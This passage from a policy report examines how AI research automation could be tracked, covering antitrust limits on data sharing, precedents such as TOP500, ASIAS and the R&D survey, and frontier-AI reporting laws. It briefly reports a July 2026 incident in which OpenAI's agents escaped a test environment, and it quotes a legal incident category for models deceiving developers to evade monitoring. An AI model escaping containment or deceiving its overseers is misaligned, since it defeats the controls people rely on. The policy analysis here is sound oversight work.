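The safe harbour came from a 1996 policy on health care, but courts and officials often applied it to other industries. The Justice Department withdrew it in February 2023. The other federal competition agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), did the same that July, saying much of the policy was outdated. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000.

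In February 2026 the FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments by 24 April on new guidance, including on data sharing. They were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no replacement seems to have appeared by early December. ITIF wants the safe harbour back and argues that no legal or economic development justified ending it. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* proposes a new "antitrust safety zone" based on a minimum number of companies, a maximum share for each, or both.

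The Agri Stats settlement is the most detailed recent guide to what the Justice Department will accept. Most statistics need at least three contributors, with none above 70%. The data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days for production decisions. Each new product category that the firm's subsidiary adds to its price reports needs at least five contributors, with none above 50%. But these terms were set for one firm that the government had accused of breaking the law, and following them doesn't protect anyone else.

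The next table applies each limit on numbers and shares to the two invented examples and to the total compute of the five AI developers in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025.

| Condition | 60, 35, 5 | 50, 30, 12, 5, 3 | Five AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| p-percent rule, with *p* at 15 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Agri Stats: three contributors, none above 70% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
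| New price categories: five contributors, none above 50% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Former safe harbour: five contributors, none above 25% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The invented figures of 60, 35 and 5 would satisfy the Agri Stats limits, even though B can estimate A's figure to within 8%. A company could therefore meet the government's terms and still reveal its confidential figures. The former safe harbour is too strict. Compute is split fairly evenly among the five developers, but OpenAI's share of about 28% and DeepMind's of about 26% both exceed the 25% limit. Restoring the old rule unchanged, as ITIF would like, might do little for frontier AI companies, because there are so few of them.

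AI companies have asked for much more than a safe harbour for statistics. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Another senior US official was more open, saying that enforcers needed to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

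Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption for agreements to slow development or coordinate releases. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that officials are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, citing a Supreme Court decision against a society of professional engineers. Many of them still wanted guidance, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently expects to challenge a plan.

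A plan to publish industry totals should be much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because each company could still train whatever it likes. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes already allow more joint safety work than the debate about exemptions suggests. Requesting a review letter on a specific set of indicators would be an easy way to test this. The request would need to name the intermediary, the delay and the recipients, and the companies should probably keep it separate from any request to coordinate their pace.

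### Copying and the public interest

Companies' best argument for secrecy is that rivals would copy them. The Justice Department accepts a version of this argument, noting that shared data can help less efficient companies improve but that quick imitation also makes innovation less worthwhile. If a leading AI company's figures help others catch up, they may also speed up the race, which many supporters of tracking want to slow. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's assessment.

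The argument is much stronger for some figures than for others. A description of a new training method lets a rival use the method. A rival that reads that compute for internal agents has tripled learns only that agents may be worth paying for, which helps it decide where to invest but still leaves it most of the work. Companies have also accepted giving rivals this kind of help when they wanted to make a point, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they published their loss curves.

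The public's interest is strongest when a company has promised to act once it reaches a threshold. Outsiders then need to know how close the company is, and it can usually tell them without explaining how it got there. For example, Anthropic's public risk report in August could have included the company's central estimate of its speedup without revealing any technique. Fear of copying is a good reason to withhold methods and perhaps recent breakdowns of compute, but seldom the overall result.

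In harder cases, someone other than the company should decide whether a figure can be removed, because figures that would help rivals are often embarrassing too, and outsiders can't tell which concern led the company to remove them. An access agreement could require the company to give the assessor a reason for every removal, such as trade secrets, security or employees' privacy, and could rule out reputation as a reason.

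## How other fields have tracked technology and pooled company data

For decades, organisations in other fields have persuaded or required companies and laboratories to disclose figures they might have preferred to keep private. The table lists six programmes that are useful comparisons for AI. The first four tracked how fast a technology was improving, and the last two pooled confidential company data.

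| Programme | Who supplies the data, and why | Who checks it | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 list of supercomputers (since 1993) | Owners of the machines, mainly for prestige | The owner runs a standard test | Pays for the fastest machines |
| US series on the cost of reading DNA (2001–2022) | Sequencing centres, as part of their funding agreements | Staff of the funding institute | Funds the centres and publishes the results |
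| US chart of record solar-cell efficiencies (records since 1976) | Companies and universities, for recognition | Independent test laboratories | Runs the chart and one of the laboratories |
| Semiconductor roadmaps (1992–2016) | Chip makers, suppliers and researchers, to coordinate their plans | Working groups from the industry | Backed a separate research consortium |
| US survey of business R&D (since 1953) | A sample of companies, because the law requires it | The Census Bureau | Collects the answers, protects them and publishes totals |
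| ASIAS, an aviation safety programme (since 2007) | Airlines and other aircraft operators, in return for comparisons with the industry and protection from punishment | A non-profit that holds the data | Pays for the programme and adds its own data |

### Self-reported scores and certified records

The TOP500 list of supercomputers started as an exercise for a small conference in Germany in June 1993, according to *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe’s First Exascale System*. The list's compilers produced a second one that November, found the comparison between the two valuable, and now publish a new list every June and November. To enter a machine, its owner runs High Performance Linpack, which times the machine solving a large set of linear equations, and submits the speed. The list shows each machine's name, location, design and score.

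Measuring speed this way avoids one weakness of counting chips, which gives only a machine's theoretical peak speed. The current leader, a Chinese machine called LineShine, reached 2.198 exaflop/s (about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), about 80% of its theoretical peak (TOP500, 2026).

But submitting to the TOP500 list is voluntary. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) describes the list as covering the machines whose owners "happened to submit" results. China had well over 200 of the 500 machines in 2019. By June 2026 it had 30, compared with 162 in the United States, according to Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). The usual explanation is that Chinese centres kept building powerful machines but stopped reporting their best ones as the United States restricted their access to chips.

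LineShine supports that explanation. It first appeared on the list in June 2026, in first place and more than 20% faster than the machine in second. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) notes that it was the first Chinese machine to lead since 2017. Anyone judging China's capabilities from the previous list would have missed the fastest listed machine in the world. In November, TOP500 (2026) reported no other big new system from China and only 27 new machines from anywhere, by far the fewest ever. The list can't show how much of that fall came from fewer new machines and how much from fewer owners reporting them.

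AI companies' largest data centres are also missing from the top of the list. All five machines above one exaflop/s belong to publicly funded research centres, although SpaceX's Colossus 2 alone has the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips. A company would have to interrupt paid work to run Linpack, and the result would reveal little about AI, because Linpack uses much more precise arithmetic than AI models need. Scores can also differ greatly between scientific tests. LineShine's score on HPCG, which depends more on how quickly a machine can move data, is only 1% of its Linpack score. The list has used the same test for 33 years, which makes old and new scores comparable, but the test is now less relevant to the work that many of the largest computers do.

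The US National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly NREL, plots the highest efficiency reached with each type of solar cell since 1976. Efficiency is the share of the light's energy that the cell turns into electricity. For its *Best Research-Cell Efficiency Chart*, NLR requires a recognised independent laboratory to measure each new record at 25 °C, under a standard spectrum of light and over a defined area. Without those rules, a developer could report a higher efficiency by cooling the cell or leaving its worst edges out of the calculation.

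The laboratories took decades to develop these methods. In Power Technology's *Solar efficiency chart*, an NREL specialist said the laboratories had kept improving their procedures, though the equipment was not especially sophisticated. Between 1988 and 1992 they built lamps with a spectrum they could adjust for every type of cell. In 2011 they began correcting for errors that affected cells with several layers.

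The chart has about 28 categories, so a promising new material doesn't have to beat silicon to appear. It also lists the maker of each record cell, which gives companies a reason to take part even when a foreign government laboratory runs the chart. For example, pv magazine's *NREL updates interactive chart of solar cell efficiency* (2024) reported that the chart had added a 33.9% record by the Chinese manufacturer Longi. A laboratory can measure the electricity a cell produces without learning how the company made it, and an outside tester can likewise score an AI model without seeing how it was trained.

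A record cell is the best sample from a laboratory, and its efficiency does not indicate the price or durability of the panels people can buy. The chart is therefore more useful as an early sign of what may be possible than as a measure of solar power in use. Benchmark records are similarly limited as a measure of how much research AI does.

### The cost of a theoretical genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) could get cost data from sequencing centres because it funded their work, so it didn't rely on prestige. From October 2001 the centres reported their costs every six months, and later every three. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that the institute used cooperative agreements. These gave its staff more say than an ordinary grant would have, without fixing the final product in advance as a contract would. The institute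 wanted the figures for planning its own projects, and the famous graph of falling costs was a by-product.

The institute calculated the cost of a human genome from the cost of reading one megabase, or a million letters of DNA:

$$\text{cost per genome} = \text{cost per megabase} \times 3{,}000 \times \text{coverage}$$

A human genome has about 3,000 megabases, or 3 billion letters. Sequencing machines read each letter more than once because a single reading contains too many errors and gaps. Coverage is the average number of times they read each letter.

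| Reporting date | Cost per megabase | Coverage | Cost per genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292 | 6 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $397 | 6 | $7.1 million |
| January 2008 | $102 | 10 | $3.1 million |
| April 2008 | $15 | 30 | $1.4 million |
| May 2022 | $0.006 | 30 | $562 |

In the six months from October 2007, the cost of sequencing a megabase of DNA fell 26-fold, but the cost per genome fell only about fivefold. Sequencing centres had switched to machines that read DNA in much shorter pieces, so they needed five times the coverage to get a useful result. AI costs can diverge in the same way when a model has a lower price per token but uses many more tokens to finish a task.

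For most of the period, the graph showed estimates of what a human genome would have cost. The centres were often reading the DNA of chickens, honeybees or tumours, and the institute applied the same price per letter to a human genome. In October 2005 its estimate was $13.8 million. The dog genome, which scientists published that year, is about as long as the human genome but had cost about $30 million, partly because prices were higher earlier in the project.

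NHGRI also changed which costs it counted. Its early figures included some of the cost of developing new technology and software. After 2004 it switched to "production" costs, such as labour, chemicals, overheads and the price of the machines spread over three years. It lists what the graph leaves out, including quality control, the development of better methods, and most of the analysis that turns raw sequences into findings. These choices are reasonable for comparing production over time, but they mean the graph shows much less than the full cost of genome research.

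Twelve centres contributed to the series in 2000, but only three did from 2008 to 2015, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio do not name them in their budget breakdown. Publishing a total for three companies would be risky, as the p-percent rule shows. The genome centres had less reason to worry because they shared a funder and worked on joint projects, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers.

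The published series stops in May 2022. NHGRI still promises regular updates on its page, which it last revised in May 2023. Sequencing had become cheap enough for many research groups to do, and they could use several kinds of machine that produce different kinds of data. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that one curve can describe all of this, and they expect no successor unless somebody needs one to manage a large programme. A series that depends on one funder's management needs can end when those needs change, even if others still find it useful.

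### A forecast the chip industry worked to meet

The semiconductor roadmaps set out what the industry needed to achieve. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was growing exponentially, a trend now known as Moore's law. The US industry published its first national roadmap in 1992, and the roadmap became international in 1998, with sponsors in Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. According to Communications of the ACM, the roadmaps formalised Moore's law and spelled out what chip makers, equipment suppliers and academic researchers would have to do to keep up with it.

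Companies had a practical reason to contribute. A chip maker can't start a new manufacturing process until its suppliers have the right machines and materials ready, and a supplier doesn't want to spend years developing a machine that nobody will need. Companies could agree on which problems to solve, and by when, without telling one another how they planned to solve them. The published roadmaps identified technical needs, gaps and possible solutions up to 15 years ahead. Seventeen international working groups shared this work until 2015, according to Semiconductor Digest.

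The roadmaps probably affected the progress they described. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan, 2017) cites several scholars who consider Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the industry worked to meet it. This helped chip makers, who wanted faster progress, but a similar effect would be unwelcome to people who track AI because they worry about its pace. If AI companies jointly published the year they expected AI to take over each part of their research, every company might treat the forecast as a deadline.

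Labels can also stay in use after they have lost their original meaning. Chip makers kept naming each generation after a smaller distance, such as 7 nanometres, long after the number stopped clearly corresponding to the size of a feature on the chip. "Automated researcher" could become a similar label if companies keep announcing one without agreeing on what it has to do.

Congress also supported the chip industry by creating SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers, because it feared losing chip manufacturing to Japan. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Tunnel at the End of the Light* reports that about 80% of the leading US manufacturers joined, while others declined. An industry of dozens of companies can still learn a lot when a fifth of them don't take part, but if one of five frontier AI companies stayed out, it might be the one furthest ahead.

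The roadmap ended when the Semiconductor Industry Association told participants that it would provide no more funding, as Singer reported in *New roadmap, new strategy*. The association's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors Examines Next 15 Years of Chip Innovation* announced the final edition on 8 July 2016 and attributed the decision to changing research needs. The engineering body IEEE started a broader successor that covers whole computing systems.

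By then, "just a few companies" were also still developing new manufacturing processes for advanced chips, according to Semiconductor Digest's *The Last Technology Roadmap*. That probably made a shared plan less useful. When only three or four companies remain, each can talk to its suppliers directly, and competitors can learn much more from its schedule. Of the six programmes, this one operated in conditions most like those of frontier AI companies, and it did not continue in its original form.

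### Compulsory answers, used only for statistics

The US government has surveyed companies about their research since 1953, under several names. The Census Bureau now runs the survey with the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), part of the National Science Foundation. NCSES reports that the 2023 survey sampled 46,000 of about 1.16 million companies, including all those known to do large amounts of research. The form goes to one coordinator in each company, who collects answers from accountants, personnel staff and research managers. The Census Bureau estimates that responding takes an average of two hours and 37 minutes.

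The law requires companies to answer and limits what the government can do with their answers. Under section 9 of Title 13, the part of US law that governs the census, the Census Bureau may use the responses only to produce statistics and may not release them in a way that could identify a business. Title 26, the tax code, adds protection for tax information. In 1961 the Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a company's own copies of its census forms, and the next year Congress changed the law to protect such copies.

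Rules like these would address one of AI companies' main objections, that regulators might use an honest figure against them. But they would also stop officials from acting on what they learned. If one company reported that AI was running most of its research with very little human oversight, the statisticians could include that answer in a national total but could not pass it to a regulator. A government that wanted both candid statistics and early warnings about particular companies would need a separate reporting duty for the warnings.

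A legal duty doesn't guarantee complete answers either. Only 71% of the sampled companies responded for 2023. The statisticians correct for this by giving more weight to the companies that did respond, and they estimate missing items. That is reasonable with tens of thousands of companies, many of them similar, but if one of five AI companies didn't respond, the other four would be a poor substitute for it.

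The Census Bureau also runs several hundred automatic checks on the answers. About two-thirds look for sums that don't add up and answers that contradict each other, while the rest flag unusual values for an analyst, who may contact the company. Similar checks could catch a company that reported its compute in the wrong unit, but they would be less likely to catch consistent figures based on the wrong definition.

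That kind of problem affected the survey in 2023, when some companies stopped including spending that had never met the official definition of R&D. The reported total was meaningfully lower than it would have been under their old practice, and NCSES did not revise the earlier years. This happened after companies had been answering questions about R&D for 70 years, so they are unlikely to agree quickly on what counts as "internal inference" or work "led" by AI. Still, the survey already collects research spending, how much of it goes to salaries, and the number of research employees. These figures cover part of what is needed to calculate capital share, though the salaries would have to be separated from compute and other costs.

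The survey's results appear too slowly to serve as a warning. Its page listed 2023 as the latest year covered and 29 October 2026 as the next release date, almost three years after 2023 ended. NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development* explains that government economists use the totals in the national accounts, where such delays matter less. Nearly every frontier AI model in use at the end of 2023 was obsolete by autumn 2026.

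### Aviation data in the hands of a non-profit

Airlines collect a lot of information about things that almost went wrong. A problem that one airline sees only once or twice may occur every week across the industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme, or ASIAS, in October 2007 to pool this information.

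Airlines feared that the data would lead to fines or reach their competitors, so the programme's principles address both concerns. According to ASIAS, members contribute voluntarily, the programme removes identifying details, and nobody may use the data to punish anyone. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data. Each airline still owns what it submits, and other members can't see it directly. The *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013) says that MITRE also calculates all the combined results.

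Participation grew slowly at first. Seven airlines signed up in 2007, and the FAA (2021) told Congress that the programme faced considerable challenges in its early years. By April 2019, 47 airlines and 88 operators of business aircraft were taking part, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2019). ASIAS now reports over 220 operators, including helicopter companies and private aviation.

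MITRE combines flight-recorder data, safety reports from pilots and controllers, radar tracks and weather records. Since 2010, airlines have been able to compare their results with an anonymous industry average. This gives them a reason to contribute, because an airline needs data from others to tell whether its rate of warnings is unusual. The public mostly sees the resulting safety notices, such as a 2014 warning about pilots starting take-off with the wing flaps in the wrong position.

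The programme has had some clear successes. In 2009 an analysis of warnings that aircraft were flying too close to the ground led to three safety measures. In 2014 the industry adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without waiting for an accident. In 2022 the programme's analysis helped bring in an angled approach to one of Denver's runways, which keeps aircraft further from those landing on the next runway. The effort to reduce the risk of aircraft getting too close had taken a decade. The largest improvement in US airline safety came before ASIAS, however. The fatal accident rate fell by 83% in the ten years before the programme began.

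Confidentiality also made the data less useful to the regulator. According to The Washington Times (2013), the FAA conceded that its agreements with the airlines somewhat limited what it could do. An FAA official argued that the airlines would not hand over the information without the agreements, and said that the system had helped officials adopt 16 major safety initiatives.

The programme's worst failure came on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, described what the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, had found. Homendy chairs the board. Pilots had filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes in the area in less than five years. Automatic position data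 had recorded far more:

| What the systems counted near the airport | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Helicopter and airplane within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| Helicopter on either of two nearby routes within 1,000 feet of an airplane | 65.6 |
| Helicopter on either of those routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 |

ASIAS had access to the position data behind the first row but did not actively monitor them before the accident. The Army was not a member of ASIAS, and the airline, which was, couldn't see the most objective measures of how close aircraft had come to each other. The airline also often reviewed collision warnings months after they happened. Many helicopter operators didn't know that their aircraft had triggered such warnings.

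The industry also had no standard definition of "too close". The counts in the table cover different areas, periods and distances, so nobody could use them together to compare airports or follow the trend. After the accident, ASIAS's first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026). The safety board recommended that the FAA adopt an objective definition and create a public database of close encounters.

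Secrecy doesn't fully explain the failure, because the FAA's air traffic organisation had access to ASIAS and several other sources and still missed the danger. One FAA system, designed to find risky events automatically, generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them mainly for compliance with the rules and classified none as a near collision. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA had not acted on recommendations from local controllers. Collecting AI companies' figures would be of little use unless a named person had to examine them regularly and knew in advance which results required action.

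### What carries over to AI

Anonymity is much harder to protect in frontier AI than in aviation because there are so few companies. If ASIAS removes the airline's name from a report about a common type of aircraft, the report could have come from any of dozens of airlines. If a report describes a coding agent that escaped a particular kind of test environment, readers might immediately know which company it came from.

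There are so few frontier AI companies that a small team of assessors could visit them all and check that they use the same definitions, whereas the Census Bureau can't send experts to interview the staff of 46,000 businesses. MITRE's role as a trusted intermediary is therefore easier to copy than the statistics it produces.

AI also lacks an agreed unit of progress. Physicists everywhere define solar cell efficiency the same way, and the price of sequencing a megabase of DNA is a clear measure even if the costs behind it need explaining. Time horizons and capabilities index scores are less well defined. Independent testing under written conditions would still help, as it has for solar cells.

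The precedents fit the inputs to AI research better than they fit the share of research that AI leads. Compute, spending and staff hours already have units, so a statistical agency could collect them much as it collects research budgets. The share that AI leads is harder to measure because somebody has to judge who led the research. Reporting both kinds of figure with equal precision in a table would hide that difference.

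The genome institute found a good way to handle fast-changing products, which are a problem for any long series. It published the raw cost per megabase and the assumptions it used to convert that into a cost per genome. When the machines changed in 2008, readers could see how much of the change in cost per genome came from cheaper sequencing and how much from the higher coverage. An AI company that reported AI's share of its research could publish the hours, logs or ratings behind the percentage, or at least show them to an assessor. Anyone with that data could later recalculate the old figures under a new definition.

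These programmes are less useful as a model for how quickly to report. ASIAS took about two years to produce its first safety measures, and the research survey takes more than two years to publish a year's results. Both cover industries where a two-year-old finding is usually still relevant. AI companies would have to report monthly or quarterly for their figures to be much use as a warning.

The greatest difference is that a high figure for AI research automation could bring restrictions, whereas a solar company that sets a record gets publicity, and no government limits how efficient its next cell may be. The fall in Chinese entries to the TOP500 suggests that, under the threat of restrictions, companies might contribute to a voluntary scheme while the figures made them look good and stop when disclosure could harm them. The data would then be missing when it mattered most.

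The survey and ASIAS reduce that risk by restricting how officials can use the data. These restrictions would suit accounts of near misses, such as an AI agent that almost deleted important research, because companies can learn from one another's mistakes without anyone knowing who made them. They would suit a threshold for dangerous capabilities much less well, because a threshold is meant to make somebody act. In aviation, the FAA also receives mandatory reports and has inspectors with legal powers, so it can still regulate airlines even though it has promised not to punish them over the data they volunteer to ASIAS.

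## What companies must already report by law or agreement

Frontier AI companies must already report to several governments, mostly about dangerous capabilities and serious incidents. The table lists the main duties, along with a voluntary agreement between six companies and the White House.

| Rule | Who reports | What, and how often | To whom | Does it reveal the pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (rules for general-purpose models since August 2025) | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Notice of very large models within two weeks; training compute on request; serious incidents | The European Commission | Partly, through training compute |
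| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of the largest models | Safety framework, reviewed yearly; a report with each new model; internal-use risks every three months; incidents within 15 days | The public and a state agency | Hardly |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | The same, but incidents within 72 hours; registration every two years | The public and a state agency | Hardly |
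| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same | As in New York, with yearly registration; yearly outside audits from 2028 | The public, a state agency and the attorney general | Hardly |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six companies, voluntarily | A roadmap for safety controls, by 31 December 2026 | The public | No |
| US securities law | Companies that sell shares to the public | Finances and major risks, on listing and then every quarter | The public | Partly, and unevenly |

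### Training compute in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep technical documentation on each general-purpose model, including the compute used to train it, the training time and the estimated energy use. The Commission's AI Office can ask to see these records. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching that level or of learning that it will. The company must also test the model for serious dangers and report serious incidents.

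The AI Office can therefore obtain figures that outside analysts have to guess, and could use them to calculate gains in compute efficiency directly. The public couldn't do the same, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California, where companies have to publish most of the information the law requires.

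The EU records also describe one model at a time and leave out experiments and the compute that agents use to do research. The rules may not apply at all to models that a company doesn't release. In *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn that the AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU.

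A voluntary Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, is more relevant to tracking AI progress. It lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider when they look for systemic risks. Under the code, companies should also estimate when they will develop a model in a higher risk tier than any of their existing models. These estimates are a kind of progress forecast, but each company defines its own tiers.

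### Three state laws with similar text

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. With each new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must list the languages the model supports in this report, but they don't have to disclose how much of the development work AI did.

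The report is due when a company makes a model available to others, so the company can use a new model for its own research for months beforehand without publishing anything about it. A separate duty covers some of that period by requiring a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

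Of the disclosures under the state laws, these summaries are the most likely to include information about automated research, though the law doesn't require them to. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes committed without human oversight, or a model evading control. A company might describe the pace of its automated research in a summary if it thinks fast automated research could lead to such an incident, but could otherwise leave it out. The summaries are exempt from public records requests.

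New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this version brought key definitions into line with California's. The reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), are somewhat stricter than California's. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days California allows, and they need the state's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than every three months.

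Large developers also have to register by 1 January 2027. Registration opened in November, when the attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The registration statement includes the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*), but nothing about how the company develops AI.

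Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their frameworks. The developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. California and New York don't require such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

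An Illinois audit could cover the pace of research if a company's framework includes a threshold for the speed of progress, as Anthropic's does. The auditor would then have a reason to ask how the company measured its progress. But each company writes its own framework and could leave the threshold out or keep it in a separate, voluntary policy.

All three states let companies redact trade secrets from published documents if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for at least five years. This protects readers better than METR's arrangement with Anthropic, in which the right to mention redactions came from a private agreement. The fines are small compared with the companies' income. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic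 Files Its S-1*), or about $1 million every eight minutes.

### Gaps in the definitions

The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may already exclude many important models, including most of the Claude models released in 2026, judging by Sam McCandlish's disclosure. If McCandlish counted compute as the state laws do, Anthropic doesn't legally have to publish reports on those models, though it publishes system cards anyway. California's law encourages but does not require companies to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

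A fixed compute threshold also becomes less suitable as training methods improve, because a company can build an equally capable model with less compute. Faster research could therefore leave more models uncovered by the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

The definition of an incident is narrow too. California, New York and Illinois use the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

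- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk actually causes harm.
- A company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

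Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars of damage from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, so only the last category could apply to it. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not trying to provoke an escape. But lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or had just found a flaw in the test environment, and about how much the incident increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, but a company that wanted to keep it quiet could have argued that it didn't have to report it.

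The public will learn only a little from the incidents that companies do report. States must produce yearly summaries of anonymous, combined data, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few companies, the states may have to leave out much of the detail to keep them anonymous.

### The 2023 federal order and the 2026 accord

The US federal government once required companies to report large training runs in advance. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, how they protected those models, and how the models performed in safety tests. They also had to report very large computing clusters. In September 2024 the department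 proposed making the reports quarterly.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before that rule was final. Under the order, officials would have had early notice of growth in training compute, a leading indicator that no current US rule covers, but they would not have learned how much of the research AI was doing. Toner and colleagues point out that the Defense Production Act could still support mandatory reports, so a future president could bring them back without a new law, though a later president could revoke them again.

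The Trump administration has preferred to work with companies instead of regulating them, and the vice president praised that choice at the launch of the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. It contains voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

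The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published the first ones, after its AI task force met the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December that the pledges were still voluntary and that the auditors had no deadline for finishing.

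Hiring an auditor by a certain date doesn't guarantee a useful audit soon afterwards. METR needed about eleven weeks to study Anthropic, so an auditor that started on 31 December and worked at the same speed would finish in the second half of March. None of the dated commitments requires auditors to measure the pace of research or publish their findings. Companies could ask their auditors to do both, and the accord would then extend outside assessment to companies METR hasn't studied in depth, such as OpenAI and Google.

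### What Anthropic told investors

Securities law protects investors, but it has also produced some of the most useful public evidence about Anthropic. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. The company has to describe its finances, business and main risks, and can be liable for leaving out something important to investors.

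Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of the document on 1 June, and the public version appeared on 26 October, almost five months later.

Anthropic's S-1 disclosed its full finances for the first time, showing revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from an accounting revaluation as Anthropic's share price rose, not from enormous research spending. The business generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. Mowshowitz also puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, which suggests how much it expects to grow.

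The filing also included the share of code that Claude writes, which became the headline of a French report, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026). In the filing, Anthropic described using AI to improve AI as central to its business, and said it would lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. Unlike the public risk report in August, the filing also warned that Anthropic might soon meet its threshold for the speed of progress. None of the AI safety laws would have required Anthropic to publish that warning.

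One company's filing can also reveal another's plans. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by the investment site Augment, notes that SpaceX's filing, not Anthropic's, disclosed a reported contract for Anthropic to rent compute from xAI at $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI's estimates of who uses which chips depend on such details.

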